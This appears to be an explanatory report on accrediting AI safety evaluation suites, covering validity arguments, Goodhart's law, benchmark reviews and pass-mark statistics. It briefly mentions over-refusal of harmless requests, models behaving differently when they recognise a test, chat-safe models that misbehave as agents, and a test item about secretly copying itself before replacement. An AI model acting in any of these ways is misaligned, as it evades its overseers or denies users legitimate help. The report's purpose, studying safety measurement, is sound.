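# Accrediting AI Evaluation Suites for Safety Claims

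## What does it mean to accredit an evaluation suite?

An AI evaluation suite is a fixed package of test questions, instructions for running them, a method for scoring the answers and a rule for interpreting the score. Developers, buyers and governments use these suites to support claims about AI systems, including claims that a system is safe for some purpose. An authorised body accredits a suite by officially declaring that a score on it is good evidence for one particular safety claim about stated users and conditions.

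Developers already cite unaccredited results on fixed sets of questions when they decide on a release and when they advertise it, and the same results appear in procurement guidelines and policy debates. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that such tests are a poor guide to how a system performs once the public is using it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on draft guidance in January 2026, and wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

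### What a test of an AI system consists of

We use one invented example throughout. A company claims that in ordinary English chat, its general-purpose assistant gives usable help with violent crime in fewer than 1 in 100 requests for it. To check the claim, a testing body runs a suite of 1,200 prompts, each requesting such help. It keeps the prompts hidden so that the company cannot train the assistant on them. A separate AI model classifies every answer as containing usable help or not.

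The names for these parts are fairly settled. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines them in a glossary for outside testers. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. An evaluation is a set of tasks given to a model. Each question or problem in it is a test item, so the example has 1,200 items. A trial is one attempt at an item, and testers often run several trials per item because the same prompt can produce different answers. A refusal occurs when a model declines to answer because of its safeguards.

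"Benchmark" is a looser word. Some people use it for a single set of items and keep "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing, but the network calls the single set an evaluation. In this report, a benchmark is a shared set of items with a scoring method, which people mostly use to compare models. A suite also includes a rule for interpreting the score, and a safety claim can't be based on a score without such a rule.

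A suite also needs a way to score responses. For multiple-choice items, a program can compare each answer with a key. Requests for help with a crime have no key, because a model can refuse or comply in too many ways to list, so a judge has to decide whether each response counts as safe. The judge can be a person, a program or an AI model. An AI judge usually works from a rubric, a written set of grading levels with criteria for each. The rubric in the example has to define "usable" clearly enough to settle whether a vague outline of a plan counts, or an answer that opens with an apology and then complies. Because an AI judge can get such cases wrong, the network advises testers to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

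The score is the share of answers that the judge marks as usable help. If the judge marks 6 of the 1,200 answers this way, the score is 0.5%.

The network's guidance mostly covers capability, meaning how well a model can do a task. It leaves out tests of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and tests of safeguards, including refusal tests. The claim about violent crime relies on refusal tests. A body accrediting the example suite could therefore borrow much from the guidance on items, judges and contamination (the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data), but it would need to find a standard for refusal testing elsewhere.

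### The score and the safety property

The score is the number of answers that a particular judge marked on a particular day, with particular settings, in this case 6 out of 1,200. The safety property is how rarely the assistant, in real use, gives usable help to the people who will actually ask for it. Inferring the property from the score takes several steps, and each can fail even if the others hold.

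The 1,200 prompts are a sample. NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes two quantities that testers often report as one number: benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the particular items in a test, and generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do across the larger population of similar questions. The company's claim needs something like generalized accuracy, and arguably more, because questions similar to the test's may still differ from what people type. Real users misspell things, persist after a refusal, or wrap a request in a story. If the suite contains only blunt requests, an assistant could refuse all 1,200 and still comply when a user persists.

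The judge's label is itself only a stand-in for whether the answer would help a criminal. The assistant may also behave differently under test than in service, because the provider runs it with different settings or because the model picks up cues that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

The size of the gap between a test result and a claim depends on the claim as much as on the test. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, distinguishes a criterion, such as arithmetic accuracy, which can be measured directly, from a construct, such as intelligence, which is abstract and can only be inferred. A high score on an arithmetic test is strong evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but very weak evidence that it is intelligent. The guide recommends asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match.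 Its worked examples are about capabilities, but the method is also meant for claims about risk.

The example claim names a language, a setting, a type of request and a rate, which makes it much narrower than "This assistant is safe", a claim about a very abstract construct. The main abstract term left in the example is "usable". Because the claim is so narrow, even a perfect result would support no conclusion about fraud, about chats in Spanish, or about a version of the assistant that can browse the web and run programs. A body that accredits the suite has to write down these limits as the context of use, meaning the stated purpose, population and conditions for which it recognises the test.

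### Four things an authority can vouch for

People who ask for "certified safe AI" may want an authority to vouch for the AI system, the organisation that built it, the body that tests it, or the test itself.

| Object | Question in the example | What a "yes" leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI system | Does this assistant give usable help in fewer than 1 in 100 requests? | Whether the next version does |
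| The organisation that built it | Does the company have sound procedures for finding and fixing unsafe behaviour? | How any one assistant behaves |
| The body that tests it | Is the testing body competent, impartial and consistent? | Whether it is running the right test |
| The test | Does a score on these 1,200 prompts support a claim about 1 in 100 requests? | Whether any given assistant passes |

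Either of these assurances can hold without the other. A first-rate laboratory could run the suite without error and report the results accurately, but if the prompts are so crude that every assistant on the market refuses them, the company's claim is no better supported than before. A well-built suite is likewise useless if a careless tester leaks the prompts. A safety claim that rests on a score needs both a sound test and a sound tester, and an authority that checks one still has to check the other.

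### Validation, certification and accreditation

"Accreditation" has a narrower meaning in the standards world than in everyday speech. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines the vocabulary. Conformity assessment means demonstrating that something meets stated requirements.

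Validation is "confirmation of plausibility for a specific intended use or application", based on objective evidence, and it concerns the future. Verification is confirmation of truthfulness, and it concerns events that have already happened or results already obtained. An inspector who checks the logs and confirms that the judge marked 6 answers out of 1,200 has verified the score. Confirming that the assistant will plausibly stay under 1 in 100 with next month's users would be validation.

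Certification is a formal statement by a third party that an object meets the requirements. A third party is independent of the object's provider and has no interest in the object as a user. A consultant whom the provider hires and controls counts as the provider. The object can be almost anything, and the standard's examples include products, processes, systems, data, designs, claims, persons and organisations. The exception is a conformity assessment body, such as a laboratory or a certifier. ISO and IEC reserve the term "accreditation" for a third party's statement about such a body. Accreditation conveys "formal demonstration of its competence, impartiality and consistent operation" in specific assessment tasks.

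In this strict sense, an authority can accredit a body but not a test. It could accredit the testing body, while a certifier could certify the assistant and the company's management procedures. The 1,200 prompts count as a procedure, because ISO/IEC define testing as determining an object's characteristics "according to a procedure". The list of possible objects is broad enough that a certifier could perhaps treat a suite itself as an object. In strict terms, one would then validate the suite for an intended use and certify the result.

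This report uses "accreditation" more broadly, to mean formal recognition by an authorised body that a suite is valid for a stated claim and context of use. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular reading and use of the score, and different kinds of validity call for different evidence. "Certification" keeps its ordinary meaning of a third party's statement about a product, system or organisation. Passing an accredited suite does not make a company accredited, and one practical merit of the broader usage is that it gives approval of the test a different name from approval of the assistant.

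Some of the strict vocabulary applies well to evaluation suites. A statement of conformity has a scope, and its issuer can suspend or withdraw it. The statement alone gives no legal guarantee. An accreditation body's authority may come from government, contracts or market acceptance, so accrediting a suite would not require a law.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Giving a measure official standing changes how people treat it, and the best-known warnings about this are fifty years old. In the early 1970s, Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England, which had come to rely on his research showing that incomes and interest rates could predict how much money people and firms would hold. Within a couple of years, the relationship broke down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, as Goodhart (1997) recalled in *Whither Now?*, but it stayed stable for a narrower measure.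 Goodhart noticed that in developed countries, the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

In a joking footnote for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once policymakers lean on it to control something. Goodhart (2006) still used the original wording. The breakdown behind the remark did not involve cheating. Goodhart blamed much of it on a change of regime that led banks to compete for deposits, while critics blamed lax monetary policy.

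Later versions of the law are blunter. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, citing Hoskin in an article on audit in British universities, gave the law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's sentence is more useful for judging accreditation because it describes a relationship between two quantities and allows for degrees. A suite is useful only while its score moves with the safety property. Goodhart's "tend to" does not specify how fast or how far that link weakens, which depends on several distinct mechanisms.

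The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar view through his work on social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), an earlier version of which he presented in 1974, Campbell argued that when people rely more heavily on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, they have more reason to corrupt it, and the indicator becomes likelier to damage the activity it was meant to measure. The number stops being informative, and the work it was tracking also gets worse.

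Campbell's plainest example is a school experiment in Texarkana, USA. Private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and were paid according to how much each pupil's test score rose. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers to items on the final test. The contractors replied that they had met the agreed goal, which was to raise scores on that test. Campbell still thought that achievement tests could be valuable indicators as long as teachers were aiming at general competence.

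The difference arose because money depended on the result. Campbell drew the same lesson from Chicago, where people trusted the census figures more than the election results, even though officials took elaborate precautions with elections and very few with the census. He thought this trust was justified, because votes decided jobs, money and power, which had always given some people a reason to tamper with them, whereas until recently the census had decided very little. He conceded that most of his evidence was anecdotal, and the Chicago comparison is an impression rather than a measurement.

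Accreditation would make an AI safety test less like that census and more like that election. Without it, a company that does badly on the suite of 1,200 prompts can point to a different test, and a company that does well gains only a marketing claim. Once an authority has recognised the suite, passing it might qualify a company for a public contract, satisfy an insurer or help the company in court, and failing it might delay a release. Every developer would also know which test to prepare for. A company could respond by making its assistant safer, as intended, or it could do what the Texarkana contractors did and defend itself the same way, by saying that the authority had asked for a score on those prompts.

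## What must be shown before a test score supports a safety claim?

The Texarkana contractors did raise the scores, but their defence was weak because a higher score was no longer good evidence that a child had learned more. Educational testers call this a problem of validity, and for most of a century they have argued about what evidence a tester needs before treating a score as a fact about a person. Most of what they worked out also applies to AI systems, although safety is harder to test for than arithmetic.

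### Validity belongs to a use of a score

Textbooks traditionally divided validity into types. A test had content validity if its questions covered the subject, criterion validity if its scores agreed with some outcome people cared about, and construct validity if it captured an abstract quality such as anxiety. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1994) objected that testers treated these types as substitutes for one another. He thought they were all evidence on whether the facts and the theory justify what people conclude from a score and what they do because of it. The answer depends on who takes the test and in what setting as well as on the questions, so it can change while the questions stay the same.

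The American Educational Research Association and two other professional bodies take much the same view in their joint *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014). They call it incorrect to speak of "the validity of the test" without naming a use. A school may have good evidence that a maths test places pupils in the right course but none that it identifies good teachers. Anyone who uses a score for a new purpose has to supply evidence for that purpose.

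Because of this rule, an accreditation has to name a claim and a context of use. A hospital that relied on the violent-crime score when buying an assistant for sorting emergency patients would need separate evidence that the score supports that use.

Messick described two ways a score can mislead. In construct underrepresentation, the test is too narrow, as the suite would be if it had no prompts about poisoning. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than the intended quality affects the score. A science test with difficult wording makes poor readers look ignorant of science, and a reading test makes pupils look like better readers than they are if they already know the passage. In a safety test, undeserved high scores are the greater worry. If every prompt contains the word "kill", an assistant that merely reacts to that word will pass.

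It can be hard to say which influences on a score are irrelevant. Suppose an assistant never refuses anything but is so inept that its advice would be useless to a criminal. It would do very well on the suite. That result is legitimate evidence for the company's claim, which concerns usable help, but it is no evidence of good safeguards, and a more capable version might fail badly.

Messick also counted the consequences of testing as part of validity, which is still disputed. Some theorists object that this confuses what a score means with whether people should use it. Shepard (2016) wants researchers to judge validity for particular uses, but thinks Messick's matrix of the aspects of validity was a mistake because it led people to separate things that belong together. Messick treated harm as a measurement problem if it arises because a test is too narrow or because something irrelevant affects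 its scores, and as a matter for social policy if it follows from an accurate result. If accreditation delays an assistant that really does help violent criminals, the lost revenue is therefore no objection to the suite. But if accreditation leads developers to train their assistants to refuse little besides prompts that look like the suite's, the score no longer means the same thing.

### From 1,200 answers to a decision

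Michael Kane, another American measurement theorist, turned this view of validity into a procedure. The tester writes out the whole argument from the test taker's answers to the final decision, including its assumptions, and then asks whether it is complete, coherent and plausible. The resulting validity argument usually has four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision.

The judge marked 6 of the 1,200 answers unsafe, but that count is accurate only if the judge applied the rubric correctly. Neat handwriting can sway human markers, and an AI judge might similarly mark an answer safe because it opens with an apology, even though harmful instructions follow. To check for such errors, the tester needs people who know the subject to label a sample of the answers without seeing the judge's labels, and then compares the two sets. The sample has to include many answers that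 the judge called safe, since six misses among those 1,194 would double the count. The tester also needs records showing that the assistant received each prompt in full and that nothing cut its answers short.

The next inference, generalisation, extends the result from these prompts to all the prompts of the same sort that the suite's authors could have written. It needs a written description of that larger set (which crimes, how much detail, what kinds of phrasing) and an account of how the authors drew their prompts from it. A second batch drawn the same way should give a similar score, allowing for chance. This step can fail unnoticed if the prompts are too alike. For example, a suite of 1,200 prompts made by rewording 40 originals tests something closer to 40 requests.

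Extrapolation requires the largest inference because it goes beyond the test. The company's claim is about how the assistant behaves with customers, and running more prompts of the same kind can't settle that. Reviewers would have to read a sample of real conversations in which people asked for help with violent crime, and compare the rate of usable help with the rate on the suite. They could also check whether real requests resemble the prompts in length and wording, and whether customers get the same version of the assistant, with the same settings, as the tester did. Even if these match closely, evaluation awareness could undermine the extrapolation, because the assistant may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

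Even if all of this goes well and the true rate is below 1 in 100, a buyer's or regulator's decision depends on further assumptions. One is that 1 in 100 is low enough. Another is that all failures should count equally, though the 6 marked answers could be six vague hints, or five hints and a workable plan for poisoning a family. A third is that rewarding this score doesn't make assistants worse in other important ways. An assistant that refused every message mentioning a knife might score perfectly on the suite but fail to answer ordinary cooking questions. To defend the decision, an authority would want evidence on how severe the failures are, how often people make such requests, and how often the assistant refuses harmless ones.

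Strong evidence for one inference does not make up for weak evidence for another. If an assessor were 90% confident in each of the four inferences, and the doubts were independent, they should be only about 66% confident in the whole argument. A suite with an excellent judge and a careful sample can still leave a safety claim poorly supported, most likely because the evidence for extrapolation is weak.

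### Which evidence a claim needs

Claims differ in how much of each kind of evidence they need. For this reason, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, bring back the older labels for different kinds of validity. They accept that validity depends on the claim but, unlike Messick, don't treat all of it as construct validity. A test that reliably predicts an outcome can be useful even while theorists disagree about what it measures. They distinguish five kinds of validity in AI evaluation, which would apply to the violent-crime suite roughly as follows.

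| Kind | Question about the suite | Useful evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Do the prompts cover the crimes and phrasings in the claim? | An expert map of the subject, with the gaps marked |
| Criterion | Does the score agree with a trusted standard, or predict a later outcome? | The rate of usable help in real conversations that people have reviewed |
| Construct | Does the score reflect the intended quality and not some other one? | Agreement with tests of the same quality, and weaker agreement with tests of others |
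| External | Does the result hold outside the test's conditions? | Further runs with long chats, misspellings and other settings |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | Refusals of harmless requests before and after buyers adopt the suite |

Evidence for construct validity has three parts. Structural evidence shows that the test items correlate with one another as the theory of the construct predicts. Convergent evidence shows that the scores agree with other measures of the same construct. Discriminant evidence shows that the scores do not closely agree with measures of something else.

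Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, to show that broader claims need more of this evidence. To claim that a model answers such questions well, a developer mainly has to show that the questions cover the subjects and that the result holds under other conditions. A claim about answering scientific questions in general also needs criterion evidence, such as a correlation with real graduate exams, which the benchmark's creators had not supplied. A claim about general reasoning needs all five kinds of evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues found the case for that claim weak, partly because nobody had separated reasoning from memorised knowledge.

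The company's claim is relatively easy to support. A reviewer can observe usable help in a conversation once somebody has defined "usable", so content and external validity matter most, followed by criterion evidence. A claim that the assistant "has robust safeguards" would be about a construct, and would depend on a theory of how that construct relates to other constructs and to observable behaviour. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that AI evaluation mostly lacks such theories.

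Criterion evidence is hard to get for safety claims because serious harm is rare, victims may never learn that a chatbot contributed to it, and privacy limits what outsiders can read. Messick allowed testers to go without one form of evidence if the rest makes a compelling argument, but the rest then has to be stronger.

### How much of this evidence benchmark authors supply

Two large reviews give an idea of current practice. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and an AI screener followed by manual checks left 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then recorded how each paper's tests were defined, sampled, scored and interpreted. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann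 and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks.

Both sets of percentages are approximate. In Bean's review, 46 papers were each coded by two reviewers, whose agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicating trends.

It is unclear what many benchmarks test. About 78% of the papers in Bean's sample defined the quality they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested, and they name "harmlessness" as a typical case. Yu and colleagues found that only 38% of the safety benchmarks they reviewed tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. These findings are compatible because an author can define a term clearly without basing the definition on an established source.

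Evidence for generalisation is scarce. Only 17% of the papers in Bean's sample drew any of their items at random from a defined set of tasks, while 12% relied entirely on convenient datasets. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Yu and colleagues classed 170 of the 210 safety benchmarks as testing known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). Only a third of the benchmark authors said which risks they had left out.

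Support for extrapolation is no stronger. Fewer than one in ten of the benchmarks in Bean's sample used complete real-world tasks, and 31% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of safety benchmarks consist of isolated exchanges with one prompt and one answer. Such benchmarks can't detect whether an assistant gives in when the user persists.

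For the decision step, 79% of the safety benchmarks rely mainly or only on the proportion of answers that pass. Thirty-six of the 210 distinguish minor harms from severe ones, and in 14 of those the authors give a principled reason for their scale. Yu and colleagues suggest at least adjusting for how often people make each kind of request:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

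In their example, the model Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of test prompts about hate and toxicity and 80.6% of those about violence and extremism. In a collection of real chats, the first topic made up 0.14% of queries and the second 0.79%. Multiplying these out gives about 7 unrefused requests per 100,000 queries for hate and about 150 for violence. A fourfold difference in failure rates has become a difference of more than twentyfold. (Yu and colleagues print a much higher figure for violence, about 1,150 per 100,000, which does not follow from their own inputs.)

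In the running example, if requests for help with violent crime were as common as that violence category, a failure rate of 0.5% would mean about 4 usable answers per 100,000 queries, or 40 a day for a service that handles a million queries a day. Whether 40 is acceptable depends on what the answers contain and what else a criminal could easily find, and a pass rate doesn't measure either.

Only 53% of the papers in Bean's sample offered any evidence of construct validity. A benchmark may still be good without this evidence, and many were built to compare models for research, not to support public assurances. But an authority that wanted to recognise an existing benchmark would usually have to commission much of the validity argument itself.

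### Safetywashing and discriminant validity

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues investigated whether many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. They gave each model a general capability score and found that it correlated strongly with the models' rankings on many safety benchmarks. A developer could use such a benchmark to present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a European Commission review of about 110 critiques of benchmarking, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues cite the finding as a further reason to question how far people can trust these tests.

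Testing specialists call this a failure of discriminant validity. The standard check comes from a 1959 paper by Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske. Different methods of measuring one quality should agree with each other, and they should agree more than measures of different qualities do, even when those measures share a method.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied a version of this check to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each one was supposed to measure, dropped eight that had technical problems or no longer separated the models, and correlated the model rankings for every remaining pair. Benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, ranked models similarly, but those for the same safety concept often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many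 correlations were near zero or negative.

They found the same pattern in the individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they tested whether one underlying trait per model predicted held-out answers as well as two separate traits did. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using separate traits raised the score by an average of 0.012 for two benchmarks of the same capability and 0.032 for two benchmarks of the same safety concept. Both gains are small, but the gain for safety benchmarks is nearly three times as large.

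Part of Ren's result held up. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others of their own kind. For example, a typical item in BBQ, a test of social bias, says that a man and a woman often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't contain enough information to tell. A model might pick the man because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly, and BBQ's accuracy score correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that this score is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

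The direction of these correlations matters as much as their strength. On privacy and unsafe behaviour, more capable models tended to do worse, which is the reverse of safetywashing. One might expect the same pattern for some real dangers. As Yu and colleagues observe, GPT-2 could not have helped anyone design a weapon, so in that respect it was safer than its successors. A strong correlation with capability therefore doesn't prove that a safety test is invalid. It most weakens a developer's claim that its safety work made a model safer, because capability could also explain the better score. It does less to weaken the company's claim about 1 in 100 requests, because that claim doesn't depend on why the rate is low.

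Models that did well on refusal benchmarks tended to do badly on benchmarks of over-refusal, which test for excessive caution, so the running example's worry about the knife and the cook is realistic. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, knowing whether two benchmarks both used an AI judge helped predict how similarly they ranked models. Knowing whether they tested the same concept didn't improve that prediction. AI judges score free-form answers, so the analysis can't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of open-ended writing. Either way, two refusal suites may agree because they share a format rather than because they both measure refusal, and an authority can't assume that one refusal suite can replace another.

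Desai and colleagues caution that the weak correlations may simply mean that safety concepts have several dimensions, in which case two good tests could disagree. They also did not remove the influence of general ability from their comparisons, though the main findings held for models from before and after October 2024. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) describe the relationship between capability scores and safety as poorly characterised, which they attribute to organisations using different judges, threat models and numbers of attempts. Checking a new suite takes fairly little work, because Desai and colleagues have published their data. An applicant could run its suite on some of the same models and report what the score correlates with.

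### Chat answers and the behaviour of agents

All of these correlations are between text-based tests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, doubt that text answers are good evidence of what an AI system does when it can act. They criticize questionnaire-style tests, in which the model reads a few lines describing a situation and then judges it or chooses a response. In one item, the model must imagine that it is a babysitter and choose between keeping the child safe and exposing it to something lethal.

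An AI agent is a language model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it information, memory and tools and carries out its commands. Inferring a broad safety claim from a questionnaire requires two assumptions. The first, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call scaffold-generalisation and focus on most, is that the bare model's answers carry over to agents that developers build from it. The second, situation-generalisation, is that behaviour in some situations carries over to the rest of real use.

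They list four differences that make the first assumption doubtful. The first is the input. A questionnaire might state that the model will be replaced tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself, whereas an agent at work would learn of the replacement from an email among unrelated ones. The second is the output, because a questionnaire offers two options, while an agent writes long sequences of commands, each of which may look harmless. Third, an agent gets feedback and adjusts over many steps. Fourth, the scaffold changes how the model reasons by prompting it to plan and by storing what happened earlier.

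The most direct evidence comes from studies that compare the same model in chat and as an agent. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models that usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out as agents, even without a jailbreak. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misbehaving model standard training based on human feedback, after which it behaved well in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks.

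Other evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite is less relevant. For instance, one scaffold raised success at a number puzzle from about 7% to 74%, but this shows that scaffolds make models more capable, not that they make them more willing to do harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary and the question open.

This criticism largely does not apply to the violent-crime suite, as long as the claim is not broadened. Its prompts are direct requests for help with a crime, not questions about how the assistant would respond to such requests, so the answers are the behaviour at issue. A claim about a version that can browse the web and run programs needs a different suite that gives the agent these tools and an opportunity to misuse them. One such suite may not be enough, because outside developers can put the same model into scaffolds that its maker has never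 seen. A context of use for an agent would therefore have to specify the scaffold as well as the model.

### Is safety too contested to test?

A more basic objection is that there may be no agreed definition of safety for a suite to measure. The contested definitions in Bean's sample and the weak correlations between safety benchmarks both suggest this. Yu and colleagues add that many harms exist only in relation to competing values, which become apparent in particular settings. When demographic groups disagree about how harmful a scenario is, Yu and colleagues treat the disagreement as information about whose values a benchmark reflects, rather than as noise to average away. If people can't agree on what counts as safe, accrediting a safety test might only make one group's preferences look like a measurement.

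The objection succeeds against broad claims. On Kane's account, a poorly defined interpretation is not valid, however much data supports it, so no authority could properly accredit a suite for "safety" or "trustworthiness". But a company can make a useful claim without either word. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that an imperfect test can still support a claim if the claim is narrow enough. An example of this kind of claim is "usable help with violent crime in fewer than 1 in 100 requests".

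Yu and colleagues give an example of narrowing with a small benchmark that covers only mental health among American adolescents. They based its severity levels on an existing clinical scale and judged the models' replies on five competences of good therapy, such as building an alliance with the patient. The prompts include open disclosures, hints, role-play and longer conversations. People still disagree about what good therapy is, but the benchmark can draw on a profession that has long worked on the question.

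A narrow claim still contains value judgements. Somebody has to decide whether "violent crime" includes resisting arrest under a dictatorship, and whether a plausible poisoning scene for a novel is "usable help". Those decisions will change the score. Narrowing the claim makes them specific enough that people can write them into a rubric, argue about them and see who made them. Reasonable critics could still reject the rubric, but they would know which decisions it contained.

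Buyers and the public want to know whether an assistant is safe, and a set of narrow claims doesn't answer that. The claims could be combined into one score, as doctors do with the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs. Desai and colleagues mention it as a measure whose parts need not correlate. Weak correlations between the parts of a similar safety score would not be a defect, but somebody would have to choose the weights, and the disagreement about values would return in full. An authority that accredits only narrow suites avoids this, but it must still consider how the suites are labelled. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suspect that readers often misinterpret tests whose names contain words like "safety" or "trust". It would be better to print the whole claim on the example suite's certificate, including the 1 in 100.

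## How much does a pass mark prove?

An accredited suite needs a pass mark, the result a system must achieve for an authority to treat it as meeting the requirement. To certify a failure rate of "fewer than 1 in 100", a pass mark of at most 11 failures on the 1,200-prompt suite, just under 1%, is too lenient. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1 in 100 would pass about 46% of the time by luck. The mark has to be strict enough that such an assistant would rarely pass.

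### From a count of failures to a bound

The simplest case is a test with no failures at all. Suppose the assistant gives usable help on a fraction p of all prompts of this kind, and the tester draws n of them independently and at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The tester then asks how high p could be before a clean result became too much of a coincidence. By convention, "too much" usually means a chance below 5%:

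(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an assistant fails none of 300 prompts, the upper 95% confidence bound on its true failure rate is 0.99%. The shortcut 3/n, known as the rule of three, gives about the same answer, 1%. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that this assistant has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 1%. That probability would also depend on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

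When there are some failures, the tester adds up the chances of every result at least as good as the one observed. With C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i prompts out of n, the chance of k failures or fewer is

P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to k

With n = 1,200 and p = 0.01, the chance of 6 or fewer failures is 4.5%, and the chance of 7 or fewer is 8.8%, so the suite can allow at most 6. The upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.98% for 6 failures and about 1.1% for 7. The running example had exactly 6 failures, the most that would still support the company's claim.

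A good assistant can easily miss this mark. One with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half what the claim allows, would pass only about 61% of the time, and even one at 0.3% would fail about 1 time in 14. With 3,000 prompts, the mark would be 20 failures, and the assistant at 0.5% would pass about 92% of the time. An authority that wants to be both strict and fair therefore has to use more prompts.

### When the judge misses failures

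These bounds assume that the judge catches every failure. Suppose instead that it misses 20% of them and raises no false alarms. If the true failure rate is p, the judge marks only 0.8p of the answers, so the tester has to divide the bound by 0.8:

0.98% ÷ 0.8 ≈ 1.23%

With six answers marked as failures, the test no longer supports the claim. The tester could lower the pass mark to 4, or keep the observed failure rate at 0.5% and run a larger test, which would take about 2,600 prompts with 13 marked failures.

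The 20% is also an estimate. If the tester got it by showing the judge 50 answers that experts had found unsafe, and the judge missed 10, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 32%. That raises the bound on the failure rate to about 1.4%. Combining two 95% bounds guarantees only 90% confidence overall. Fifty known failures are also hard to collect when the assistant produces about six per test. The tester would probably have to get them from weaker models, whose failures may be easier to spot.

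False alarms have the opposite effect and are much cheaper to find than misses, because experts can simply reread the 6 marked answers.

### These prompts, or all prompts like them

The bounds also treat the prompts as random draws from a larger population, which is the generalisation step in a validity argument. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), which NIST published in February 2026 as AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues show that accuracy on the fixed items and accuracy over all similar items need different margins of error. A tester who runs each of n prompts T times faces two sources of variation. Let B be the variance between prompts, meaning how much the chance of failure differs from one prompt to another, and W the average variance between repeated answers to the same prompt. The standard errors are then roughly

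- for these items: √(W / nT)
- for all similar items: √(B / n + W / nT)

Suppose 12 of the 1,200 prompts get usable help half the time and the rest never do, so a single run produces about 6 failures. Running every prompt ten times cuts the standard error of the failure rate on these prompts from 0.14 to 0.05 percentage points. The standard error for the wider population of prompts they were drawn from falls only from 0.20 to 0.15, and more repeats can't take it below 0.14 because they don't show how the assistant would handle prompts outside the test. A company that reports 12,000 trials on 1,200 prompts therefore has less evidence about that population than one that tests 12,000 different prompts once each.

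A perfect score on a suite made by rewording 40 requests would show only that the failure rate was below about 7%, if the assistant treated all rewordings of a request alike.

Keller and colleagues recommend that testers consider a generalized linear mixed model, which other fields use routinely and AI evaluators rarely do. A simple version is

log( p / (1 − p) ) = θ − β, with β drawn from a normal distribution

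Here p is the chance that a given AI system gets a given item right, θ is the system's ability and β is the item's difficulty. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses the same equation, the Rasch model, for AI test items. The model is "mixed" because it estimates a fixed ability for each system but treats the difficulties as random draws from a population. To estimate generalized accuracy, the tester averages the chance of success over that population, including items that are not in the test.

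In a safety test, a "right" answer would be a safe one. An assistant with θ = 5.3 fails about 0.5% of the time on an item of average difficulty (β = 0) and about 9% of the time on an item with β = 3, so a few hard items can account for most of the failures.

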